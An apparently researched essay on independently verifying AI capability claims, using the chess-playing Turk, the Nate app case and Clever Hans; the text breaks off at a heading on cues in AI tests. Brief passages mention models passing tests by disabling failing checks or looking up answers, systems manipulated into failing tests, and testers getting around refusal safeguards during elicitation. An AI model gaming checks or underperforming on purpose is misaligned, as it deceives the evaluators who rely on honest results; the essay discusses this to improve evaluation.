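# How capability claims about AI systems can be independently verified

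## What a capability claim says and what would verify it

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system can do a given task at a stated success rate under stated conditions. Companies make such claims when they release products, researchers when they publish results, and officials when they judge that a system is or is not yet dangerous. Nearly everyone who relies on such a claim had no part in the work behind it. Independent verification means that someone other than the claimant determines whether the claim is true.

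The problem is older than computers. The Turk, a supposedly chess-playing machine first shown in 1770, had a person inside. Methods for verifying capability claims are still unsettled. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for testing language models, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

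Much of the current dispute is about frontier models. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its results across a wide range of general tests trail those of the best models by at most a year. Because the state of the art advances, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, so a claim about "frontier AI" needs a date.

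### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company announces that its AI "does bookkeeping." No test could refute that. A testable claim might be that version 2.1 of its Tally system, with a spreadsheet program and no human help, can match a small firm's bank statement to its invoices for at least 90% of small firms. The system would get one attempt per firm, lasting at most 30 minutes and costing at most $5, and would succeed if an outside accountant could find no error. This claim specifies the system, the task, the conditions, the standard of success and the success rate. If any of these is missing, the company can explain away a failure.

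A capability claim first needs to identify the system, including its version, any human help and its tools. If the company leaves out the version number, it can dismiss any failed test by saying that the tester used the wrong release. If it leaves out "no human help", the product can include a clerk who quietly corrects the entries. Tools are part of the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A scaffold may let the model run the code it has just written, read the error message and try again. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations had no scaffold and treated models like chatbots. A poor score on such a test is weak evidence of how the same model would perform inside a good scaffold.

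Building a scaffold is one form of elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out what a model can do. Other forms include better prompts, more computing time and extra training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have.

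Published research often leaves these details out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing. Among full texts on models with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. They estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They describe a composite case in which a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, with no reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. Claims that AI fails at a task therefore need the same details as claims that it succeeds. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the verdicts would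 change.

A capability claim can easily name a broader task than the one tested. A company that shows its model can match invoices will be tempted to claim that it can do bookkeeping, of which matching invoices is only one part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, gives a more serious example: a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology and provide little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

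Conditions are where the numbers move most. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, testers ran frontier models at a range of budgets, counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The testers also estimated the length of cyber task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model that figure was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours at 50 million. Both figures are correct, and neither means much without its budget. (More computing does not help everywhere. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.)

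The standard of success, "no error that an outside accountant can find", specifies who marks the work and what counts as a pass. Even official-looking tests can get this standard wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a simulated airline service desk with 50 tasks, but discarded 24 because earlier researchers had found wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and similar faults. A model can also pass without doing the task, for instance by looking up the answers online or switching off the check that it was failing, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union.

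### Once, reliably, never

The success rate needs more care, because people use "can" for three different claims, and each calls for different evidence.

To verify a claim that a system did something once, a single success is enough if it was observed closely enough to rule out a trick. Sometimes one success is all that matters, since a formal proof is valid even if it was found on the thousandth try. But one success is weak evidence about the next attempt. If a system succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A company that films ten attempts and releases only the best one will therefore show a success more often than not, even though the system usually fails.

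Evaluators write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. These can differ widely even for a good system. If Tally gets a month's accounts right 90% of the time, it is almost certain to get at least one of ten months right, but has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. Pass@k is a fair measure when failures do little harm and someone can easily recognise a success. For accounts that nobody will check again, pass^k is closer to what the customer needs.

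Verifying the claim that a system does something reliably takes a sample of tasks, and preferably several runs of each. Two systems can both average 50% if one always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task in every run. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with a measure of consistency, the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. The first system scores 1 and the second 0. The distinction also limits the arithmetic above, since repeated attempts help the second system a great deal but not the first. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, and found that models able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Newer models were considerably more accurate but only a little more reliable.

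The sample also has to be large enough and resemble the work in question. If Tally handles 90 of 100 randomly chosen firms correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 82% to 95%, so the company's claim of "at least 90%" is still unproven. If the company chose the firms, the interval is not a valid estimate of the true rate. Even well-funded testers can have too few trials. AISI said the samples in one set of cyber results were large enough to show that larger budgets helped, but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

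"It cannot do this" is the hardest of the three to support. Suppose a system fails in all of 60 independent trials. If its true success rate were 5%, 60 straight failures would still happen about 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). So the trials show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 straight failures. If a thousand people each try the system once, even a 1% success rate means about ten successes.

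That bound holds only for the conditions of the trials. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated network attack named "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen only failures, however many runs they tried, and would not have learned whether the models could finish with a higher limit.

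A claim that a system cannot do something therefore depends on how hard someone tried to make it succeed, and most such claims would be more accurately stated as "the system did not do this, with this much effort". AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old, lists ways to improve a system's performance: rewording prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on similar tasks, getting around the safeguards that make it refuse, and building a scaffold. AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to the best results a determined user might achieve. It also raised the concern that someone might manipulate a system into failing particular tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents its results as a conservative lower bound because it used a single simple scaffold.

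Conversely, testers overstate what a model can do when they adjust the prompts until it passes a particular set of questions and then report the score on those same questions. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to tune the prompts on 70 to 80% of the questions and keep the rest unseen for the final score.

### Four requirements

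Even when a claim is complete and supported by a good score, the score may have an innocent or dishonest explanation other than the claimed capability. Access, replication, logging and adversarial scrutiny each rule out a different alternative explanation.

Access is what an outside examiner may see, use or change, including the system's outputs, the running system, its internals and its records, and whether the examiner may question staff. Examiners need access to rule out hidden human help. If Tally runs on the company's own computers and the tester receives only finished accounts, the tester can't tell whether Tally or human clerks produced them. How much access is enough depends on the claim. To find out what a model could do if misused, AISI asks for a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to train it further. Brundage and colleagues,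 who focus on whole companies and their safety practices, want auditors to see training processes and governance records and to interview staff.

Replication means that people other than the claimants reproduce the result using the same or equivalent methods. It tests whether the result depended on luck or special conditions, such as a prompt whose exact wording happened to suit the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reruns often reveal errors in the original testing or biases in the scoring. The Forum also says that a full rerun is expensive, may require information that the developer keeps secret, and never matches the original exactly because the models' outputs vary from run to run.

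A log is a record, made during the run, of what the system and people did. It guards against undisclosed intervention, such as an engineer restarting a stalled run or picking the best of five answers. The International Network asks evaluators to keep every input and output, along with the model version and settings, and to label which runs were for debugging and which were the real test. Without those labels, a lucky debugging run can be reported as the official result. A log that only the claimant has held is weaker evidence, since the claimant could have edited it.

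Adversarial scrutiny is examination by people who are trying to show that the claim is false, and who choose the tests. It rules out a favourable choice of tasks. If Tally's makers picked firms with a dozen tidy invoices each, neither full access nor a perfect log nor a hundred successful reruns would reveal the problem. Someone would have to test Tally on messier records, such as a box of crumpled receipts.

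### Watching, rerunning, designing

The choice of tasks also separates a demonstration from a test. The party making the claim selects the tasks and conditions for a demonstration, while someone else selects them for a test. A demonstration can therefore be honest and still show only that the system did the selected tasks once.

Outsiders can be more or less independent of the developer. They are least independent when they only watch. The accountant sits in the company's office while Tally does the accounts of a firm the company picked. Outsiders are more independent when they rerun the developer's own test, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "confirmation". The accountant takes the same hundred firms, repeats the work and checks the marking. This catches mistakes and flukes but leaves any bias in the choice of firms. In what the Forum calls a "robustness" assessment, outsiders apply their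 own methods, so the accountant brings firms the company has never seen. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to set their own measures and criteria, and note that developers can currently heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information.

A model's developers usually know best how to get good work out of it, so an outsider working alone may fail to do so and wrongly report that the model is weak. For this reason, AISI wants regular technical discussions with the developer before and during testing. It also wants protection from the developer, including guarantees that the company will not log the test questions. AISI writes and approves its methods and the general form of its report before it starts work on the model, which makes it harder for anyone to change the standard of success after seeing the results.

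## The chess-playing Turk and later machines with hidden operators

In 1769, during a Frenchman's magnetic experiments at the court in Vienna, Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official with a gift for mechanics, told the Empress Maria Theresa that he could make something more surprising. About six months later he had built the Turk, a figure in Turkish dress sitting behind a chest with a chessboard on its lid. The figure moved pieces with its left hand, shook its head at illegal moves, and usually won. After Kempelen died in 1804, the machine passed to Johann Maelzel, a Bavarian musician and showman who toured Europe with it and, from 1826, the United States.

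Neither owner quite claimed that the machine could play chess. Kempelen called it a "bagatelle" and attributed its effect to a bold idea and a lucky choice of illusion. Maelzel let audiences infer from the performance that it could play. Edgar Allan Poe, who saw the show many times, reported in his 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player* that whenever anyone asked Maelzel outright whether it was a pure machine, he replied "I will say nothing about it." Poe thought this showed that it was not, because Maelzel's income depended on people believing in the machine and he would have said yes if he could have done so honestly.

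### Inside the chest

Before each game Maelzel let the audience inspect the machine. Robert Willis's *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player* (1821) describes the routine from the London shows. Maelzel wheeled the chest in and unlocked a small cupboard at one end of the front, which seemed to be full of machinery. He opened a door behind the same cupboard and held up a lighted candle, so that light glimmered through the wheels. He took the candle away and locked the back door. Returning to the front, he pulled out a long drawer and took from it the chessmen and a cushion for the Turk's arm. Next he opened the large, almost empty cupboard beside the small one, front and back, and held the candle there too. With the front doors still open, he turned the chest round, lifted the Turk's robe and opened two more doors, in the figure's trunk and thigh. Finally he shut everything, spent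 some time adjusting the works from behind, and wound the machine up with a key.

A human operator sat inside the Turk throughout. *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857), by Silas Weir Mitchell, gave the fullest description of how he stayed hidden. Mitchell's father had bought the machine after Maelzel's death and got it working again. The operator's low seat slid on greased runners along nearly three feet of iron rail. While Maelzel showed the small cupboard, the operator sat behind the closed doors of the large one. Once Maelzel had locked the small cupboard's back door, the operator slid across behind the dummy machinery, and Maelzel could safely open the large cupboard. The operator's legs went behind the drawer, which looked as deep as the chest but had a movable back and stopped more than a foot short. Pulling out the drawer also gave the operator time to move.

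(Mitchell actually has the man starting in the small cupboard. Evans (1939), in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*, quotes a correction by George Allen, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who pointed out that earlier witnesses had seen the doors open in an order that requires the man to start in the large one. Willis and Poe both give the order that Allen gives.)

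With the doors shut, the man could not see the board above him, so he tracked the pieces from below. The opponent's chessmen contained magnets, and a small iron disc hung on a balanced lever under each of the 64 squares. A magnetic piece held the disc beneath it up against the wood. When someone lifted the piece, the disc dropped and swung for several seconds, and when the piece came down on another square, the disc there rose. Working by a light inside the figure's body, the man copied the move onto a pegboard in front of him and chose his reply.

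The hidden operator played his reply with a pantograph, a jointed frame that repeats at one end a movement made at the other. When he put its steel point into a hole on a square of his own board, the Turk's hand moved to the same square on the board outside. A slight twist opened the fingers. He also ran some wheels whose only purpose was to make noise.

### Why spectators thought they had seen everything

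Maelzel showed the parts of the chest one after another, and when he wheeled it round with its front doors swinging, nearly half of the inside was out of sight. Willis noticed that most people still went home believing the whole chest had stood open at once. Karl von Windisch, whose letters had introduced the machine to readers in 1783, made the same mistake in print, writing that Kempelen had all the doors open together. Willis checked this against Kempelen's drawing, published with the same letters, and found the two back doors closed.

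The inspection fooled audiences partly because Maelzel allowed so much of it. He held a candle in the large cupboard, where anyone could already see there was nothing to find. After locking the back door that mattered, he left his keys hanging in the other one. According to Poe, he would roll the chest to any part of the room during a game and let a visitor leave a powerful lodestone on top of it. Rolling the chest ruled out a wire through the floor, and the lodestone counted against the theory that a magnet pulled the arm, but neither test could detect a man in the box. Poe also wrongly took the lodestone test to rule out magnetism altogether, when the man inside was using magnets to follow every move.

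Better access did not necessarily help, either. After Maelzel's death, the elder Mitchell let pupils from a Philadelphia girls' school look at and touch the open chest as they pleased. They did not find the young man inside, who was watching them through gaps in a partition.

Maelzel never let anyone see the machinery while the Turk was playing. Willis stressed this point, arguing that an inventor who had really built a chess-playing mechanism would want to show at least some of it in motion, if only to prove that there was no trick. Secrecy could not explain the refusal, he argued, since Maelzel was happy to show the same wheels standing still.

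### Willis and the key

Willis's best argument concerned the winding. A machine that runs on a spring or a weight has to take in as much energy as it gives out, so how far the key is turned should bear some relation to the work the machine does afterwards. Willis recorded that the Turk once made 63 moves on a single winding. At other times Maelzel rewound it after seven moves, or three, and once, apparently absent-mindedly, after none. The key seemed to make the same number of turns each time.

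If one full winding powered 63 moves, and every move used about the same energy, the spring would have room for only a ninth of a winding after seven moves, about a twentieth after three, and none if the machine had not moved since it was last wound. But the key always turned the same amount, so it could not have been winding such a spring. Willis concluded that the key turned freely, perhaps with a ratchet attached to make the sound of winding.

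A single odd rewinding would not prove much, because a spring far bigger than necessary could absorb some extra turns before it was full. The whole pattern is much harder to explain that way. Poe later reached the same conclusion from the sound of the winding. He wrote that anyone used to hearing machinery being wound could tell at once that this key was connected to neither a weight nor a spring.

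Showing that the key drove nothing did not prove that a person was hidden in the chest, so Willis argued by elimination. He divided automata into "simple" ones, which run on mechanism alone, "compound" ones, in which a person secretly steers real machinery, and "spurious" ones, which only look mechanical and have a person doing everything. He ruled out a simple automaton because machinery moves in fixed and uniform ways, while chess requires a mind. He thought a compound one very unlikely because the machinery would have to reach any square on command, and the only person who could plausibly be steering it, Maelzel, often stood well away from the chest during play. That left a spurious automaton, and Willis drew a chest of his own design in which a full-grown adult could hide through the whole inspection. He concluded only that a hidden player was probable, which is about as much as his evidence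 supported.

The premise that no mechanism can play chess is of course false, though it lasted a long time. Evans was still asserting it in 1939. But the argument does not need it. Someone with no opinion on whether machines could play chess should still have been suspicious of this one, because the key drove nothing and Maelzel hid the works whenever they were supposed to be running. Those are facts about the Turk. The premise is about machines in general, and it would condemn an honest machine just as readily. Anyone who still held it in 1997 would have had to conclude that there was a person inside Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. (Kasparov did suspect human help, though for different reasons.)

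### Poe and the machine that should always win

Poe began with a general argument much like Willis's. He reasoned that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could be a pure machine because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. Since no chess move follows necessarily from another, he concluded that a mind must be choosing the Turk's moves.

Poe then listed 17 observations. The most famous is that the Turk sometimes lost. He argued that a true machine would always win, since anyone who discovered how to make a machine win one game would only have to extend the same principle to make it win them all. This is wrong because playing chess and playing it perfectly are very different problems. A machine that follows the rules, looks a few moves ahead and judges positions roughly will beat some opponents and lose to others. Deep Blue, for example, lost a game in the match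 it won.

The Turk's results were also poor evidence of anything, since Maelzel managed them. He generally had it play from a set of 17 endgames, positions with few pieces left. According to Mitchell, whoever moved first in these could win, and the Turk always claimed the first move. Maelzel agreed to a full game only when he was sure of the outcome. He could also arrange a defeat. Evans describes a game in Baltimore against the elderly Charles Carroll, the last surviving signer of the Declaration of Independence, in which the Turk was about to give checkmate. Maelzel stopped play, took a light and went to "adjust" the machine, and Carroll won. Nobody kept a record of such interruptions, so a list of wins and losses would mainly have reflected the results that suited Maelzel's show.

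Some of Poe's other observations were much better. He noticed that Maelzel occasionally varied the routine, for instance by opening the drawer first. (Willis had seen no variation and found that suspicious in itself.) But Maelzel never opened the large cupboard before he had closed the small cupboard's back door and pulled out the drawer, and he never opened that back door while the large cupboard was open. If the order had been only habit, some of the variations should have broken these rules too. The variations showed that the fixed parts of the routine mattered, and those were the parts that would hide a man.

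Poe also noted that a man named Schlumberger travelled with Maelzel's show and had no obvious job except packing and unpacking. He was seen just before and just after the Turk's performances, but never during them. When he fell ill in Richmond, the Turk did not perform until he recovered, and Maelzel gave another reason for the break. Poe had heard a similar story about an Italian in Kempelen's party. These episodes are close to an experiment that tests whether the machine still works without a particular person. The New-York Spectator's summary of the essay that June highlighted Schlumberger's absences.

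Poe seems to have trusted his abstract argument more than his observations. In a footnote to the original printing in the Southern Literary Messenger, he wrote that the abstract argument had already settled the matter, and that he was adding some of the observations to persuade friends who found them more convincing. His friends were right to want the observations, because the abstract argument has since failed.

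One of Poe's observations is still puzzling. The opponent played at a separate table, and Maelzel copied the moves from one board to the other. Poe noticed that the Turk's left shoulder moved slightly about two seconds before its arm did. If the opponent took back a move just after this twitch, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had not yet changed the Turk's board. Poe concluded that whoever controlled the arm could see the opponent's table. The hidden operator in Mitchell's account could see only iron discs, which would not have moved. Perhaps he heard something, or perhaps Poe was mistaken. Poe did not say how many times he saw this happen.

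### Where the man sat

Willis and Poe were both wrong about where the hidden player was during the game. Willis thought the player sat up inside the figure once the doors were shut, watched the board through the Turk's waistcoat, and put his left arm into the Turk's left sleeve. Poe also thought the player looked out through the chest, which Poe took to be gauze, but he thought the player reached across his body to work the arm with his right hand. Poe was especially pleased with this idea because it explained why the Turk played left-handed. He thought his account also explained why there were six candles on the Turk's board and only one on the opponent's table.

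As Evans says, if Mitchell's account is right, there was no peephole. In that account, the operator stayed down in the chest and followed the game using discs and a pegboard. Poe's explanation of why the Turk played with its left hand would then be wrong too.

The discs should not have come as a surprise, because Joseph von Racknitz, a baron in Dresden, had published a similar design in 1789, with magnets in the chessmen, magnetised needles under the squares and a pegboard for the hidden player. But he wrongly thought the player lay behind the drawer, where only a small, thin person would fit. Willis worked out how a grown man could stay hidden during the inspection. He gave the width of the hidden space behind the drawer as about 14 inches, and Mitchell later reported "rather more than a foot". But Willis did not realise that the man could follow the game without seeing it. Between them,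 Racknitz and Willis had published most of the answer by 1821. Poe thought Racknitz's theory silly, and mistook the German word for "baron" for his surname.

### Why a sighting did not end the show

Before Poe wrote, two boys had already seen the operator climb out of the Turk. In late May 1827, they got onto the roof of a shed in Baltimore that overlooked the back of Maelzel's exhibition room. It was very hot, and after the performance Maelzel rolled the Turk behind its curtain, opened the shutters and took the top off the chest. Schlumberger climbed out in his shirtsleeves. One of the boys told his father, and on 1 June the *Baltimore Gazette* ran the story under the headline "The Chess-Player Discovered".

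The report did very little damage. Maelzel treated it with contempt. The *National Intelligencer*, an influential Washington newspaper, decided that he had planted it to keep the public interested, and other papers left the story alone. Allen, who later pieced the episode together, thought that people wanted the secret to be a deep one and would not believe that two boys had found it.

That was surely part of it, but the evidence was also of a kind that is easy to dismiss. Two unknown witnesses had seen something once, and nobody else could go and look, because the Baltimore season closed the day after the article appeared. When Maelzel reopened in October he had a new attraction, a moving panorama of the burning of Moscow, and he offered the Turk only to private parties. Some people had also ruled out a hidden man on grounds that no sighting was likely to touch. Robert Gilmor, a Baltimore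 merchant who saw the show that May, wrote in his diary that it would be "a contemptible trick", unworthy of so clever an inventor. (He later changed his mind.)

In the same year an American inventor named Walker exhibited a working copy of Maelzel's chess-player. The New York papers thought it as good as the original, except that it played worse chess. Maelzel was worried enough to offer a thousand dollars for it, but Walker turned him down. The public preferred the original, and the copy failed as a show. It should still have shown them that the effect was no evidence of a thinking machine, since a local mechanic could produce it by putting a person in a box.

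In 1834 a French player named Mouret, who had worked inside the Turk, sold the secret to a Paris magazine. Since he was paid for it, he might have made it up. The elder Mitchell, a Philadelphia physician, wanted to see for himself. In 1840 he bought the Turk for $400, recovered the money from a club of subscribers who would share the secret, and spent the summer reassembling the machine. He then got into the chest and worked the arm. He found no sign of any way to run the machine without a person inside.

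That settled whether the Turk had needed an operator. The 1857 article is less reliable on details. The elder Mitchell dictated the description nearly twenty years after the repairs, and fire had destroyed the machine in 1854, so no reader could check it. Allen corrected the article's order of the doors and its claim that Kempelen's player had lain behind the drawer. Mitchell had apparently seen the plates in Racknitz's book and, knowing no German, taken them for pictures of the real Turk.

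Later machines also hid human players. In an 1885 issue of The Cornhill Magazine, a contributor recalled easily beating a chess automaton at the Crystal Palace in London and being able to tell roughly where in the figure its player was hiding.

### The call centre behind the app

With software, the hidden operators can be much further away. Nate was a shopping app founded in 2018 by Albert Saniger. Customers could use it to buy a product from any retailer's website with one tap, and Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and confirm the order. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the share of purchases the AI completed by itself was "effectively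 zero", and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines filled in the forms by hand. Fortune (2025) reported that there were also workers in Romania. These are allegations, and the law presumes Saniger innocent.

Maelzel had said nothing, but prosecutors say Saniger told investors that Nate could "transact online without human intervention", apart from some "edge cases" that the AI could not handle. Plenty of honest automated services pass their difficult cases to people, so finding a few workers in a call centre would not have shown that the claim was false. In Willis's terms, investors thought they were buying a simple automaton with an occasional helper, but prosecutors say it was a spurious one. The dispute is over the share of orders that the AI completed without human help, and only a count of orders can settle it.

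Prosecutors say that Nate had such a count on an internal "automation rate dashboard." They say Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret, and told people who asked that it was a trade secret. An investor could not have found out by placing an order, because the sneakers would have arrived whether software or a person had filled in the form.

Before the 2021 holiday season, Saniger allegedly had his engineers build "bots" to complete some of the purchases, after repeatedly telling people that Nate did not use what he called "dumb bots". So even a purchase with no human involved might not have shown that the AI worked. An examiner would also have needed to see which program had placed each order.

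Schlumberger's illness suggests a test that investors could have asked for. Nate could have disconnected the call centre for an hour while an outsider placed a few hundred orders on websites they chose. If the AI handled everything but the edge cases, most of the orders should have gone through. The outsider would also have needed the order records, to rule out bots, and some assurance that nobody was working from a different building.

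As far as the public knows, nothing like that happened. The technology publication The Information reported on the allegations in 2022, according to Gizmodo, and the indictment followed about three years later. By then, prosecutors say, Saniger had raised more than $40 million. Investors had asked him questions before investing, but he could choose what to show them. Prosecutors can compel a company to hand over its records and can question its staff under oath, which is far more access than an investor or an outside tester normally gets. In this case, that access came after the investors had put their money in.

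White & Case, a law firm, sees the indictment as a sign that the Justice Department is growing more confident about bringing criminal cases over "AI washing", the lawyers' term for false or inflated claims about a company's use of AI. Its *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* treats the Nate case as part of a longer series. In an earlier case, described by lawyers at Quinn Emanuel, the claimed work was never done, by AI or by people. Kubient, an advertising-technology company, told investors in its share offering that its AI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, it had analysed "no actual data". The former chief executive pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day.

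Maelzel's policy of saying nothing might not protect a company today. Quinn Emanuel cite a series of SEC cases, several unrelated to AI, in which a company's technology either did not work or worked only with manual labour or other firms' equipment that the company had not disclosed. The SEC treated the failure to disclose as fraud.

Still, a court answers a narrower question than a customer or an engineer would ask. The case against Saniger depends on what he told investors and what he knew at the time. The court can decide whether he lied without establishing how well AI could complete an online checkout in 2021, so a verdict either way would provide very little evidence about that.

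## Clever Hans: honest demonstrators, expert witnesses and a false conclusion

Maelzel knew there was a man inside the Turk, and prosecutors say Saniger knew about the call centre. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, seems to have sincerely believed that his horse Hans could do arithmetic. So did several naturalists and riding experts who watched Hans in 1904. Nobody was cheating, but they were wrong, because Hans was getting his answers from the people who asked the questions. A test in which the questioner did not know the answer showed this, and such tests are still the standard way to find out whether an answer comes from the performer or the questioner.

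Von Osten showed Hans around noon each day in a courtyard and charged nothing. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, told the time from a watch, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. He tapped faster when the answer was a large number, as if he already knew the total.

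Hans also answered people other than von Osten. In July 1904 the zoologist and explorer Schillings arrived as a sceptic and was soon getting correct answers while von Osten was away, so anyone who still suspected a trick had to suspect Schillings too.

### What the commission examined

Carl Stumpf, director of the Psychological Institute at the University of Berlin, called for an investigation, and thirteen men carried one out on 11 and 12 September. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo, a physiologist and several army officers. They examined whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. In his introduction to Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), the main account of the case, Stumpf describes the group as a kind of court of honour for von Osten and Schillings.

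Each man watched a different part of von Osten, such as his eyes or his right hand, while the circus manager, Paul Busch, watched his behaviour as a whole. They saw no signals. Von Osten then bent down behind another questioner's back, and Hans still made very few mistakes.

The commission correctly reported that there were no tricks. It said it had also excluded unintentional signals "of the kind which are at present familiar", and recommended a serious investigation. Many people took the report to mean that Hans could think, though it did not say so. Stumpf later explained that the commission had ruled out only the signals that trainers normally use, which Busch would have noticed whether or not von Osten meant to give them. He admitted that he had not expected a horse to see movements that a circus manager missed.

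The commission had tried a blind test, and the result was a clue. While von Osten was indoors, Schillings gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten then came back and asked Hans to do a calculation with it. In most of the five trials, Hans tapped the original number instead of the answer. Pfungst later suggested, without being sure, that Hans had got the number from someone in the courtyard who remembered it. The commission had a more convenient explanation, which was that Schillings had twice told the horse to "repeat" the number for von Osten.

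### Pfungst's experiments

Pfungst, a psychologist at Stumpf's institute, ran the full investigation that autumn, mostly in a tent in the courtyard. Hans answered reliably only for von Osten and Schillings, so Pfungst first got the horse used to him. Soon Hans answered Pfungst as reliably as he answered them.

He then mixed questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. If Hans failed only on the second kind, tiredness or a bad mood could not be the reason. In one run von Osten held up a card showing an 8 without looking at it, and Hans tapped 14. Von Osten then looked at the card and asked again, and Hans tapped 8.

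For the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man heard the other's number, so only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. The men repeated each problem immediately, changing only that they now knew the sum, and Hans got 29 of 31 right.

Keeping the questioner ignorant of the answers was not enough. In a calendar test, Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know those four answers. When Pfungst chose more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out, Hans failed.

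Hans evidently needed someone present who knew the answer. To find out how the answer reached him, Pfungst planned to block the horse's senses one at a time, starting with sight. He put large blinkers on Hans and had the questioner, who knew the answer, ask from out of Hans's sight, then step forward into view and ask again. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could.

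Popular accounts usually quote the blinker figures, 89% and 6%, and often present them as the result of the whole investigation. These figures do not conflict with the addition figures, because the two tests varied different things.

| Test | What varied | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | Questioner's knowledge of the number | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
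| Adding whispered numbers | Questioners' knowledge of the sum | 3 of 31 (10%) | 29 of 31 (94%) |
| Large blinkers | Hans's view of the questioner | 2 of 35 (6%) | 89% of 56 |

An earlier pair of blinkers had nearly misled the investigators. They were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which made it seem that Hans was right more than half the time without seeing anyone.

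Von Osten's own theory was that Hans could hear questions that people only thought. He tested it by blocking the supposed sound, for instance by closing his nose and mouth. Hans got 19 of the 20 blocked trials wrong and all 28 unblocked trials right. However, von Osten knew which trials ought to fail, and his expectations presumably affected how he moved, so the experiment was less well controlled than it looked. When Pfungst repeated the test, Hans answered correctly even in some of the blocked trials.

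Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten raised his head slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst had observers with stopwatches check whether the questioner or the horse moved first. When Pfungst or Schillings asked the questions, the questioner's head usually moved before the horse reacted. The timings for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, were less clear.

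Pfungst then settled the question by making Hans give wrong answers. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. He did 26 such trials, with similar results, though some popular accounts say he never made Hans answer wrongly. Hans also tapped faster when Pfungst bent further. Von Osten bent lower when he expected a large number, so the faster tapping was not a sign that Hans knew the answer.

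### Pfungst plays the horse

The explanation had so far rested on a handful of people, so Pfungst took the horse's place in the laboratory to see whether others made the same movements. A volunteer stood beside him and concentrated on a number while Pfungst tapped with his hand, stopping when he saw the volunteer's head move. Of 25 people, none of whom knew what he was looking for, 23 gave him the signal, usually by moving less than a millimetre.

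Pfungst also asked twelve people to think of one of four or six words, such as "up", "left" or "no", and tried to name it from the movements of their heads and eyes. He was right in 73% of 350 trials, while guessing would have been right in about a quarter at most. People who knew about the movements still found them hard to suppress. Pfungst himself had been signalling to Hans for some time before he noticed he was doing it.

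This explains why Schillings was a convincing but poor witness. He was honest, but he could not report movements he did not know he was making. Von Osten was furious with Hans when the first blinker tests failed, but by the next day he believed in him again. He later forbade further experiments.

### Cues in tests of AI

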